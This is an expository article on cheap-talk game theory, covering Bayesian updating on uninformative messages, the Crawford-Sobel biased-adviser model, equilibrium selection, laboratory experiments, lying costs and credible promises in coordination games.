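# Cheap talk and the effect of noisy or uninformative messages on beliefs and trust

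## How a message changes a rational listener's beliefs

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, is not binding, and can't be immediately verified by the listener. Examples include a job applicant's description of her own abilities, a colleague's promise to be at the restaurant by eight, and a government's assurance that it doesn't want a conflict. Game theorists have studied such messages since the early 1980s, mostly to find out when a listener who knows that the speaker can lie without penalty should believe any of what the speaker says.

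In the standard model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message. The receiver hears it and chooses an action. Both care about the action, but neither cares about the message for its own sake, which is why this is called cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still have effects. A receiver who acts on false information makes mistakes, and if those mistakes also hurt the sender, the sender has a selfish reason to tell the truth.

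Economists contrast cheap talk with costly signals and with checkable evidence. Suppose every worker wants the highest wage, regardless of ability, while the employer wants to pay for ability. If workers can only talk, all of them claim to be brilliant and the employer learns nothing. If they can take a degree that is harder for less able workers, the able can set themselves apart by taking it, though they spend time and money doing so. If they can produce evidence that nobody can fake, the best worker produces hers, the next best does the same to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down the ranking. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives piano skill as an example of such evidence. With a piano in the room, a player can prove that she is at least this good, but not that she is no better. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguishes evidence from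 talk by whether lying is possible, since people with verifiable information can withhold it but cannot misstate it.

### State, plan and type

A receiver may want to learn about three things. The state is a fact about the world that the sender knows, such as whether a bridge is safe. The plan is what the sender is going to do, such as whether she will drive over the bridge herself. The type is what the sender privately knows about herself, such as her motives, costs and honesty, or whether the builder is paying her. Trust here means the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being an honest or well-disposed type. Many game theorists use "type" for everything the sender privately knows, which is harmless in a model with only one unknown but confusing when a single message can give information about both the bridge and the sender.

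Announcing a plan can give the speaker a reason to carry it out, whereas claiming that a bridge is safe or that the speaker is honest doesn't make the claim true. Farrell and Rabin describe Susan and Roberto, who are leaving in separate cars and want to eat together at one of their town's three good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him to drive there, and so she now wants to drive there too.

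### Bayes' rule in odds form

A receiver starts with a prior, her probability for a hypothesis before the message, and ends with a posterior, her probability after it. Bayes' rule links the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this message if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that for a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A receiver can likewise treat a message as a test that honest and dishonest senders pass at different rates.

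For example, a receiver might think there is a 0.30 chance that a sender is trustworthy, which is odds of 3 to 7. She knows that trustworthy senders send a garbled message 20% of the time and untrustworthy ones 60% of the time. If she gets a garbled message, the likelihood ratio is 20/60, or one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 7 and the probability that the sender is trustworthy falls to 0.125. If she gets a clear message instead, the ratio is 80/40, so the odds double to 6 to 7 and the probability rises to about 0.46.

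| Message | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Chance overall | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 20% | 60% | 48% | 0.125 |
| Clear | 80% | 40% | 52% | 0.46 |

If both kinds of sender garble equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 7 and trust stays at 0.30 whichever message arrives. This is true whether the shared rate is 5% or 95%. A message that is equally probable under every hypothesis being considered gives no information about which one is true, so a Bayesian does not change their beliefs on hearing it.

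How easy a message is to understand doesn't determine how much it reveals about its sender. In the table, the garbled message cuts the receiver's odds by two thirds even if she can't make out a word of it. A clear "you can trust me" doesn't change her odds if every sender would have said it.

### Why trust cannot rise on average

Before any message arrives, the receiver in the example can calculate her expected belief after it. She expects garbling 48% of the time and clarity 52% of the time, so her average posterior is 0.48 × 0.125 + 0.52 × 0.4615 = 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30, which equals her prior.

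A rational listener's posterior, averaged over the messages they might hear, equals their prior, whatever the messages are and however the speaker chooses among them. The probability of a message times the probability of the hypothesis given that message is the probability that both occur. Summing over all messages gives the probability of the hypothesis, which is the prior. A listener who expected to be more trusting after the message would therefore already have reason to be more trusting now. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the technical statement that beliefs are a martingale, along with the converse that any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some signal.

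The result can help catch bad reasoning. A listener who would think less of a politician for dodging a question must be prepared to think more of him for answering it. If she would think less of him either way, she should already have had a lower opinion of him before he responded.

This result also limits what a sender can gain by changing how he talks. Suppose untrustworthy senders stop garbling their messages, and the receiver knows it. Clear messages now come from 80% of trustworthy senders and all untrustworthy ones, so a clear message lowers trust from 0.30 to about 0.26. Only trustworthy senders still garble messages, so a garbled message raises trust to 1. Average trust remains 0.30. The change helps untrustworthy senders only while the receiver keeps using the old rates, because every message they send is then clear and raises trust to 0.46. No way of talking can raise average trust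 if the listener understands how the sender talks.

The receiver calculates this average before she knows what kind of sender she faces. The sender does know, so he should expect a different average. In the example, a trustworthy sender can expect the receiver's trust to average about 0.39 after the message, since he is clear four times in five. An untrustworthy sender can expect about 0.26. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the general result: if a hypothesis is true, its expected posterior is never below its prior, and the two are equal only when the signal contains no useful information.

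The protection can be very weak, though. Their example is a die that Alice thinks has a 0.1 chance of being loaded to show five a little too often. If it is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of lowering her belief that it is, and on average that belief rises only from 0.1 to 0.10064. An honest sender gains trust on average but can easily be unlucky. The trustworthy sender in the table garbles his message one time in five, and trust in him then falls to 0.125.

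Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, extend the point to any two people who start from different beliefs and agree on how the signal works. When there are two possibilities, each person expects information to move the other's belief towards his own, and expects more informative signals to move it further. Honest senders should therefore want messages to be informative, and dishonest senders should want them to be uninformative. If the untrustworthy sender in the example could get everyone to garble their messages at the same rate, the listener's expected trust in him would rise from 0.26 back to 0.30.

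### Persuasion with a fixed average

Persuasion is still possible, because a receiver's action can change when her belief crosses a threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example. A judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if the probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must by law report whatever it finds. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfectly revealing one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result, which occurs 60% of the time, raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. In the other 40% of cases she knows the defendant is innocent. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals her prior, as it must. Yet she convicts twice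 as often as she would with a perfectly revealing investigation, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed this one.

The prosecutor's influence on the judge depends on his duty to report, and a cheap-talk sender has no such duty. Without it, he would announce incriminating findings every time. The announcement would then be equally likely for the guilty and the innocent, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) gives two conditions for cheap talk. The receiver's posteriors must average to her prior, as always, and a sender who has learned the state must not gain by switching to a message that would produce a different one of those posteriors.

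### Equilibrium and babbling

So far the rates at which senders garble have come from nowhere. In a game they come from what senders want, and what senders want to say depends on how receivers will react. The usual way to close this circle is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, breaks into three requirements:

- Each sender, given what he knows, picks a message that gets him the best available reaction.
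- After each message, the receiver picks the action that is best for her given her beliefs at that point.
- Those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule and the way senders actually talk, for every message that someone sends.

About messages that nobody sends, Bayes' rule is silent, since it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who is applying to a firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits people of high ability and an undemanding job that suits people of low ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. In the first version of the example, Sally also wants the job that suits her. She can tell Rayco her ability, and Rayco can believe her, because lying would get her the wrong job. Both sides are doing the best they can and Rayco's beliefs are correct, so this is an equilibrium.

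There is another equilibrium, in which Sally's messages are unrelated to her ability and Rayco ignores them. Sally has no reason to be informative if Rayco won't listen, and he has no reason to listen if her messages tell him nothing. He therefore gives her the undemanding job, which is the better choice when she is equally likely to have high or low ability. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, however closely the players' interests align. The sender's messages are unrelated to what he knows, and the receiver takes the action that is best given her prior beliefs, whatever she hears.

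Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when interests coincide and the players share a language. Listeners start from what words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Someone who treats Susan's remark about Eatery 2 as meaningless noise will, they say, tend to eat alone. The usual technical devices for ruling out implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling. They restrict what a receiver may believe after a message that nobody sends, but Sobel points out that any cheap-talk outcome can arise with every message in use. For instance, senders can pick at random among several phrases that the receiver reads the same way.

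Players may not settle on the most informative equilibrium. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She wants Rayco to hire her as a well-paid manager who chooses the task, and Rayco will do so if it cannot tell which task is right. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her. This equilibrium exists only because Rayco interprets everything she might say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. In practice, she would decline to comment and Rayco would understand that she had named neither task.

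Babbling looks much more reasonable when interests clash. If Sally in the first example wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, she would say whatever got her the job, true or not. Her words would then carry no information, and Rayco would ignore them. An able Sally would end up in the dull job, which is worse for both her and Rayco. Under Sobel's general condition, the receiver takes the same action in every case if all types of sender rank the receiver's actions the same way and none is indifferent. When the conflict is milder, some information can be conveyed, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* for an adviser with a moderate bias.

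In pure conflict, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. The receiver can always ignore the message, so she never does worse in equilibrium than under babbling. The sender can always choose his message at random, regardless of what he knows, which makes it useless to the receiver, so he never does worse either. Since any gain for one would be a loss for the other, neither can do better. Some information might still pass in equilibrium, but none that benefits the receiver. Wolitzky adds that the result requires exactly opposed payoffs and does not extend to players who merely rank the actions in opposite orders.

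In the garbled-message example, if every sender simply wanted the receiver's trust and could choose how to talk, nobody would choose to garble, and garbling rates of 20% and 60% could not last. The difference must have another cause. It may be noise, meaning random error between what the sender sends and what the receiver gets, if untrustworthy senders have less reliable communication channels. It may also be obfuscation, the deliberate choice of a vague or evasive message when a clear one was available, if untrustworthy senders have something to lose by committing to a clear claim. The receiver can apply the odds rule without knowing the cause, but she needs to know it to predict whether the pattern will hold next week.

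### How an empty message can still matter

The claim that an uninformative message changes nothing depends on four conditions, any of which can fail: the message is judged against a particular question, the receiver knows how senders talk, senders' habits don't change, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule.

A message can inform a listener about one question but not another. Suppose trustworthy and untrustworthy senders garble their messages at the same rate, and both types garble twice as often when the news is bad as when it is good. A garbled message then doubles the odds that the news is bad but gives no evidence about the sender's type.

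The receiver may also be unsure how often some senders garble their messages. Suppose her initial trust in the sender is 0.3, and she knows that trustworthy senders garble 20% of the time. For untrustworthy senders, she knows only that the rate is between 10% and 60%, with no idea which end is more likely. After a garbled message, her trust could reasonably be anything from 0.125 to 0.46, so she can't tell whether the message should raise or lower it.

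Noise can also change what senders are willing to say, because a receiver who knows the channel is noisy reacts less strongly to any single message. Random error adds no information itself, but Sobel lists outside randomness among the things that enlarge the set of possible equilibrium outcomes. In some games, the receiver learns more through a noisy channel than through a clear one.

Real receivers may not update by Bayes' rule at all. Some react to signals they know to be uninformative. For them, the arithmetic above describes what they should believe, and their actual beliefs may differ.

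## A biased adviser and how much advice can convey

Many advisers want nearly the same thing as the people they advise. For example, a government official may agree with the minister about which projects deserve money but want each to get a bit more than she would choose. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of this situation, and most later work starts from one simple version of it.

Suppose the state is the right budget for a project, in millions of pounds, and is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The official knows the right budget and sends a message to the minister, who doesn't know it. She then sets a budget. Her loss is the square of the distance between the budget she sets and the right one. His loss is the square of the distance between the budget she sets and the one he prefers, which is the right budget plus b. The minister knows his bias, b. If b = 0.05,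 the official always wants £50,000 more than she would want if she knew the right budget.

She can't rely on exact figures. If she took them at face value, an official who knew the right budget was 0.40 would say 0.45. If she subtracted 0.05 from whatever he said, he would say 0.50. He can undo any fixed discount by adding the same amount to his claim.

Coarse statements can work because they let the official exaggerate only by a lot, when he wants to exaggerate a little. Suppose he can say only "low", which gets him a budget of 0.2, or "high", which gets him 0.7. If the right budget is 0.3, he wants 0.35. That is much closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so he says "low".

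### Why each interval is longer than the last

In equilibrium the official reports which of several intervals contains the state. When the minister learns only that the state lies in some interval, her best budget is the midpoint. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from x to y and the next from y to z. An official whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between reporting the lower interval and the upper one. Otherwise officials just to one side of y would switch. His ideal budget, y + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

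y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. The first interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

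| Right budget | What the official reports | Budget the minister sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "low" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "medium" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "high" | 0.733 |

The minister's expected loss is about 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if she hears nothing. Low reports are more precise than high ones because an official who wants bigger budgets has little reason to say "low" falsely, so "low" can identify a narrow range of states. He would like to say "high" anyway, and that report covers more than half of the possible states.

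A larger bias leaves room for fewer intervals. At b = 1/4, a second interval would require the first to have length zero, so the official's message conveys no information. With this bias, even an official who knows that the project deserves no money wants a budget of 0.25. He is indifferent between admitting the truth, which gets him a budget of 0, and sending an uninformative message, which gets him 0.5. With any larger bias, he strictly prefers the uninformative message. Wherever the minister drew a line between "low" and "high", officials just below it would say "high".

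| Bias | Most intervals possible | Minister's loss with the best advice | Her loss if the official decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The last column shows what happens if the minister lets the official set the budget. He sets it too high by exactly b, and she loses b². Dessein found that she does better by delegating than by relying on cheap talk whenever cheap talk could convey any information, a result Kartik discusses in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Most of the minister's loss in this model comes from information the official can't credibly pass on, and only a small part comes from his wanting a different budget.

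A cleverer vocabulary wouldn't let the official convey more. Suppose the minister sets a smaller budget after one message and a larger one after another, and the official is indifferent between them when the state is s. He sends the first message only when the state is s or less, so the minister sets the smaller budget no higher than s. His ideal budget at s, which is s + b, lies halfway between the two, so the larger one must be at least s + 2b. Any two budgets the minister might set are therefore at least 2b apart, and only a limited number of them fit between 0 and 1. This limit applies to one message over a reliable channel, and a channel that sometimes garbles messages can convey more.

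It also depends on the state varying smoothly. If the right budget can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, an official with a small enough bias will tell the whole truth, because even the smallest lie would leave the budget further from his ideal. Wolitzky works through this case with a bias of 3/16, which is too large for full honesty. When the right budget is 0, the official would rather have 0.25, which misses his ideal by 1/16, than 0, which misses it by 3/16.

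### Lying without fooling anyone

Crawford and Sobel describe the official as adding noise to his signal, but he is choosing to be coarse, not randomizing. The model also doesn't specify his exact words. As Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, the official might say "the right budget is 1" whenever the state is in the top interval. He would almost always be lying when he said this, but the minister would still correctly conclude that the state is in that interval.

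She can still be worse off because of what a particular official says. Suppose the right budget is 0.48 and b is 0.05. The official says "high" and gets 0.733, which is 0.25 too much. Had he said "medium", she would have set 0.3, which is only 0.18 too little. This counts as deception under a definition by Sobel that the survey quotes, because another message would have led her to a better action. It can happen even though she understands exactly how officials choose their messages and her beliefs are right on average, because she can't distinguish this official from the others who say "high".

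### Choosing among equilibria

With b = 0.05, there is an equilibrium with three intervals, another with two, and the babbling equilibrium with one. The two-interval equilibrium is the one described above, with the messages "low" and "high" and a cut at 0.4, and it gives the minister an expected loss of 0.0233. Before the official learns the state, both players prefer three intervals to two and two to one. The official's expected loss is always the minister's plus b², so anything that reduces her uncertainty also helps him. Crawford and Sobel thought this was a good reason to expect the most informative equilibrium.

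But the official speaks after he has learned the state, and by then he may prefer the coarser language. If the right budget is 0.1, he wants 0.15. The two-interval language gets him 0.2, which is closer to what he wants than the 0.067 he gets with the three-interval language.

Farrell proposed a different test, based on the fact that people share a language and can always say something new. When the players are babbling, the minister always sets 0.5. An official could then say, "The right budget is below 0.267. You can believe me, because only officials in that position would want you to believe this." If she believes him, she sets 0.133. Officials with states below 0.267 do prefer 0.133 to 0.5, and all the others prefer 0.5. The claim is true of exactly the people who would want to make it, so she has good reason to believe it, and babbling fails the test. Farrell called such a message a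 credible neologism.

The same test also rules out the informative equilibria. In the three-interval equilibrium, an official can say, "The right budget is above 0.756." If she believes this, she sets 0.878, and all officials with states above 0.756, and no others, prefer that to the budget they were getting. In Crawford and Sobel's model, whenever an informative equilibrium exists, no equilibrium passes the test. Sobel (2007), in lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, gives this as the problem with credible neologisms. A test that every equilibrium fails can't be used to predict which one will occur, but de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal have adapted it by measuring how strong an incentive senders have to deviate from each equilibrium. In their experiments, people strayed further from equilibrium when that incentive was stronger.

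Chen, Kartik and Sobel's condition is weaker and works better here. It applies only to the official with the lowest possible state. Every official wants his state to seem higher than it is, so an admission that it is the lowest is easy to believe. An equilibrium fails the condition if the lowest official would rather admit his state than follow the equilibrium. In the example he wants 0.05, and admitting his state gets him 0. Babbling gets him 0.5 and the two-interval equilibrium gets him 0.2, so he would rather admit his state in both. The three-interval equilibrium gets him 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so he follows it. With a uniform state and quadratic losses, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

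The condition has some support beyond its intuitive appeal. One can add a few senders who always tell the truth and a few receivers who always believe what they are told, or assume that lying leaves senders slightly worse off. The condition then holds in the limit as these departures from pure cheap talk shrink to zero. Wolitzky notes that the argument also assumes that officials with higher states make higher claims and that the minister responds to higher claims with higher budgets. It is unclear whether a little honesty would be enough without that assumption.

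### Advice about several things at once

A salesperson on commission is a harder case, because what he wants doesn't depend on the facts. If he sells only one thing, he is in the same position as Sally when she wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, and the buyer learns nothing from what he says.

A seller with two goods can credibly tell a buyer which is better. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the buyer will take at most one good. Each good is worth between 0 and 1 to her, independently and with all values equally likely. The seller knows both values. The buyer knows only what walking away is worth to her, which is also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, she expects each good to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If he tells her which good is better, she expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with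 probability 2/3, so both gain. He has no reason to lie, since naming either good gives him the same chance of a sale.

The goods needn't be symmetric for this to work. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that some informative equilibrium exists under quite general conditions, as long as the state has at least two dimensions and the receiver acts on her average estimate of it. In the two-dimensional case, a line divides the possible states, and the sender says which side the truth is on. He will usually prefer the receiver to believe one side. If the line is rotated by half a turn, the two sides swap places and his preference reverses. At some angle in between, he must be indifferent, so he has no reason to lie.

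Lipnowski and Ravid studied how well such a sender can do. In one of their examples, retold here with a broker, a client is equally likely to be suited to fund 1 or fund 2. The broker earns 1 if she buys fund 1 and 2 if she buys fund 2, and she buys only if she is at least 75% sure that a fund suits her. If he tells her nothing, he earns nothing. In his best equilibrium, he recommends fund 2 to every client it suits and to a third of the clients suited to fund 1. He recommends fund 1 only to clients it suits, so she follows that recommendation. A recommendation of fund 2 is right exactly 75% of the time, which leaves her indifferent between buying and not buying, and she follows it half the time. He therefore earns 1 on average whichever fund he recommends, so he is willing to recommend fund 1 even though he earns more when she buys fund 2. If he could commit in advance to the same pattern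 of recommendations, she could follow all of them, and he would earn 5/3 on average.

These results require the sender to be exactly indifferent between his messages, and Wolitzky doubts that they are robust. If each seller slightly preferred selling one of the goods, for reasons the buyer can't see, he would recommend that one, and she would learn about his tastes instead of the goods.

Battaglini showed that when the state has several dimensions, a receiver can generally learn everything from two advisers, even if neither is indifferent to her decision. She asks each adviser about a direction in which his interests match hers. Vespa and Wilson tested this in the laboratory and found that it worked reasonably well when the directions of common interest ran along the horizontal and vertical axes of the problem as people saw it. When finding those directions required rotating the axes, senders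 exaggerated in the direction they favoured.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested the basic prediction many times, and Blume, Lai and Lim's survey covers the main studies up to 2017. In the first study, Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji used four possible states and four actions, and repeatedly rematched four senders with four receivers over twelve rounds. Senders could name any run of neighbouring states. When the players' interests were closer, receivers matched their actions to the state more often and earned more, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies. Cai and Wang later found the same pattern with five states and nine actions.

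Cai and Wang focused mainly on biases so large that babbling is the only equilibrium. Senders still told the truth more often, and receivers believed them more, than the theory predicts. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz found something similar in a market where sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality. In equilibrium, talk would have been useless and no one would have traded. But many buyers believed the sellers' favorable descriptions, and they often bid more than the asset was worth. Talk increased trade, mainly because buyers were gullible.

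Extra honesty doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. Cai and Wang's senders and receivers earned about as much on average as in equilibrium, but both would have earned more if the receivers had interpreted the messages correctly.

The evidence is mixed on whether people learn to avoid this with experience. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle had six senders and six receivers play a game for 40 rounds in which senders in one state want the receiver to know it, and senders in another state want to be mistaken for them. In equilibrium the receiver can't tell the two apart. Yet in the last five rounds, senders in the first state got their favourite action every time. Some senders in the second state imitated them, but too few to prevent this. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon, by contrast, each receiver heard from two senders whose biases she didn't know. Over 24 or 32 rounds, the senders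 exaggerated more and more until communication broke down.

### Lying costs and shallow reasoning

Perhaps people just dislike lying. Kartik studies a model in which lying makes the official worse off by k times the square of the gap between his claim and the truth. This loss could come from guilt, the risk of an audit, or the time spent falsifying the accounts.

In this model, lying costs lead officials to make inflated claims that the minister can partly decode. Suppose b and k are both 0.25, so that pure cheap talk would convey nothing. An official whose state is 0.1 then claims about 0.48. The minister knows how much officials inflate, and correctly concludes that the state is 0.1. If he had told the truth, she would have concluded that the state was close to 0. Each official has to claim more than those with lower states to set himself apart, but no one can claim more than 1. In this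 example, officials with states below about 0.275 reveal them exactly, and everyone above that claims 1. The minister's expected loss is about 0.032, compared with 0.083 under babbling and 0.0625 if she let the official decide.

In general, lying costs make some communication possible whenever b is less than k + 1/4. Kartik also shows that senders have similar incentives when the receiver might be gullible. If one receiver in five takes claims at face value, a sender has to consider how such a receiver will respond, and this affects him much like a lying cost with k = 0.25.

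The other explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. Economists' level-k models start with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. A level-1 sender exploits the believing receiver, a level-1 receiver corrects for that, a level-2 sender exaggerates further to beat the correction, and so on. Cai and Wang assigned 75% of their subjects to a level, requiring that a subject's behaviour match the level's predictions more than 60% of the time. Most of the senders they classified were at level 1 or 2. Under the large bias, a level-2 sender says "9", the highest state, whatever the truth is, and "9" was by far the most common message. Equilibrium theory doesn't explain why people would favour that message. The level-k model also explains why excess honesty didn't raise earnings, since truthful senders and trusting receivers were few and seldom met.

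Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eye movements and found that they looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, as people would if their reasoning started from the truth. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or mental effort, so it fits both a reluctance to lie and limited reasoning. Wood fitted a statistical model that included both explanations and found that both mattered, with limited reasoning mattering more.

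Neither a dislike of lying nor level-k reasoning seems sufficient alone. A dislike of lying doesn't explain why receivers are so trusting, because a rational receiver would allow for exaggeration. Level-k models are usually meant for people's first attempts at a game, so they don't easily explain over-communication that stays stable for 40 rounds. In Minozzi and Woon's data, senders also exaggerated much less than a level-k model implied, which suggests some were reluctant to lie.

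### When the adviser will be back tomorrow

An official usually advises the same minister more than once. If she eventually finds out what the right budget was, she can threaten never to listen to him again if he lies. When both care enough about the future, this threat can keep him completely honest, and she can act on everything he knows.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) examines a weakness in this threat. Once the official has lied, ignoring him hurts them both. They would both rather forget the lie and return to honest advice, and since they can talk freely, they can agree to do so. An official who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. She knew his bias from the start, so the lie gives her no new reason to distrust him, and ignoring him would only be a punishment. When she is unsure of his motives, he also loses her trust by lying.

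Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore consider only arrangements in which the players never face a future that both would swap for another one in the same arrangement. To be credible, a punishment must leave the minister at least as well off as she normally is. This means she cannot get everything she wants. If she normally did almost perfectly, she would have to do at least as well while punishing the adviser. She could do that only by believing nearly everything he said, and then he would profit from lying.

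A compromise is still possible, in which the official tells the truth and the minister gives him part of the extra money he wants. With a bias of 0.05, Kivinen and Kuzmics's equations imply that in the arrangement that is best for her, she adds about 0.017 to the right budget each round. If he lies, she still believes him afterward but refuses for a while to set any budget above about 0.90. She loses no more from this than from the usual concession, so she is willing to do it, and he loses enough that lying doesn't benefit him. Her expected loss falls to about 0.0003 per round, compared with 0.0159 for the best advice in a single meeting. His falls from about 0.018 to 0.001.

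Even an extremely biased adviser is useful in this setting. As the bias grows without limit, the minister's loss in her best arrangement rises only to about 0.017, a fifth of what she would lose with no information. In a single meeting, by contrast, she would learn nothing from an adviser with a bias of 0.25 or more. But the arrangement requires that the players are patient, that a new state is drawn independently in every round, and that the minister can check afterwards what the right budget was.

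## A promise to cooperate that any player would make

The minister wants to learn a fact her official already knows, but listeners often want to know what the speaker will do. Roberto can believe Susan when she names a restaurant, because she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong one. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, described a game in which both players do best by cooperating, but a player who plans not to cooperate still gains by promising to cooperate. He argued that such promises carry no information.

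Farrell and Rabin illustrate the game with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who must each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes two people. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing, and the other does slightly better than if both had hunted rabbits, because she has the rabbits to herself. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
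|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both hunt rabbits. Both do better when they both hunt stag, but hunting stag is riskier. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if p is more than 7/8.

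Suppose Artemis can first say, "I will hunt stag." If she means it, she wants Calliope to believe her, because otherwise she gets nothing. If she plans to hunt rabbits, she also wants Calliope to believe her, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and Calliope should be no more confident than before that Artemis will hunt stag.

### Two tests of a promise

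Farrell and Rabin call a statement about the speaker's plans self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" is both. Artemis's promise is self-committing, since she wants to hunt stag if she expects Calliope to, but it isn't self-signalling. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, a promise to cooperate is neither.

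Aumann thought a promise had to be self-signalling to be credible. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate, because Artemis would break her promise only if she doubted that Calliope would act on it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that Calliope will hunt stag, she expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from rabbits, so she makes the promise and breaks it. At 95%, she expects 8.55 from stag and 7.95 from rabbits, so she keeps it. Calliope faces the same calculation, so whether people keep such promises depends on whether they expect each other to keep them.

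Farrell had pointed out in 1988 that it may matter whether the speaker chooses her message or her action first. If Artemis has already set her rabbit snares, she can gain from talking only by sending Calliope after a stag. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling in that case. If Artemis speaks before she acts, her promise may make her more confident in Calliope, and so change what she does.

A promise to cooperate can be uninformative even when the players share a language. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, assumes that a listener may ignore a message or take it literally but never reads it as its opposite. Lo then repeatedly removes every strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. In a game where a couple want to go out together but disagree about where, the only remaining outcome is that the speaker names her favourite place and both go there. In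 a game like the stag hunt, the procedure removes only the message "I won't cooperate". Every speaker therefore promises to cooperate, but the listener still doesn't know what the speaker will do, and every combination of actions remains possible.

### Speakers who will never cooperate

Aumann's argument relies on a speaker who has decided not to cooperate, but she has no solid reason for that decision in his game. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) describes a game in which a player can have such a reason. Two firms each decide whether to invest in a new technology. A firm that invests pays a cost and gets back 100 if the other firm invests too. Firm 2's cost is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. If its cost is 110, firm 1 will never invest.

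Without communication, neither firm invests. Even if a low-cost firm 1 were certain to invest, firm 2 would gain 10 four times in five and lose 90 one time in five, for an average loss of 10.

Whether talk helps depends on how each firm's investment affects the other firm, apart from the return on that other firm's own investment. Suppose firm 1 loses 1 if firm 2 invests. A high-cost firm 1 then wants firm 2 to stay out, so it admits its cost. A low-cost firm 1 also tells the truth, in which case both firms invest. Now suppose each firm gains 1 from the other's investment. Joint investment is more attractive to both than before, but a high-cost firm 1 now wants firm 2 to invest and will claim that its cost is low, so neither firm invests in any equilibrium.

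Baliga and Morris prove that this holds more generally. If the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker always prefers the same one, no information passes in equilibrium, just as when Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability. They also show that the speaker can reveal everything if he always wants the listener to choose her best response to what he will actually do, and if telling the truth leads to the outcome he would pick if he could commit in advance. The second condition fails if, for instance, a low-cost firm 1 would rather both firms kept the old software, because it then pretends to have high costs so that firm 2 won't invest.

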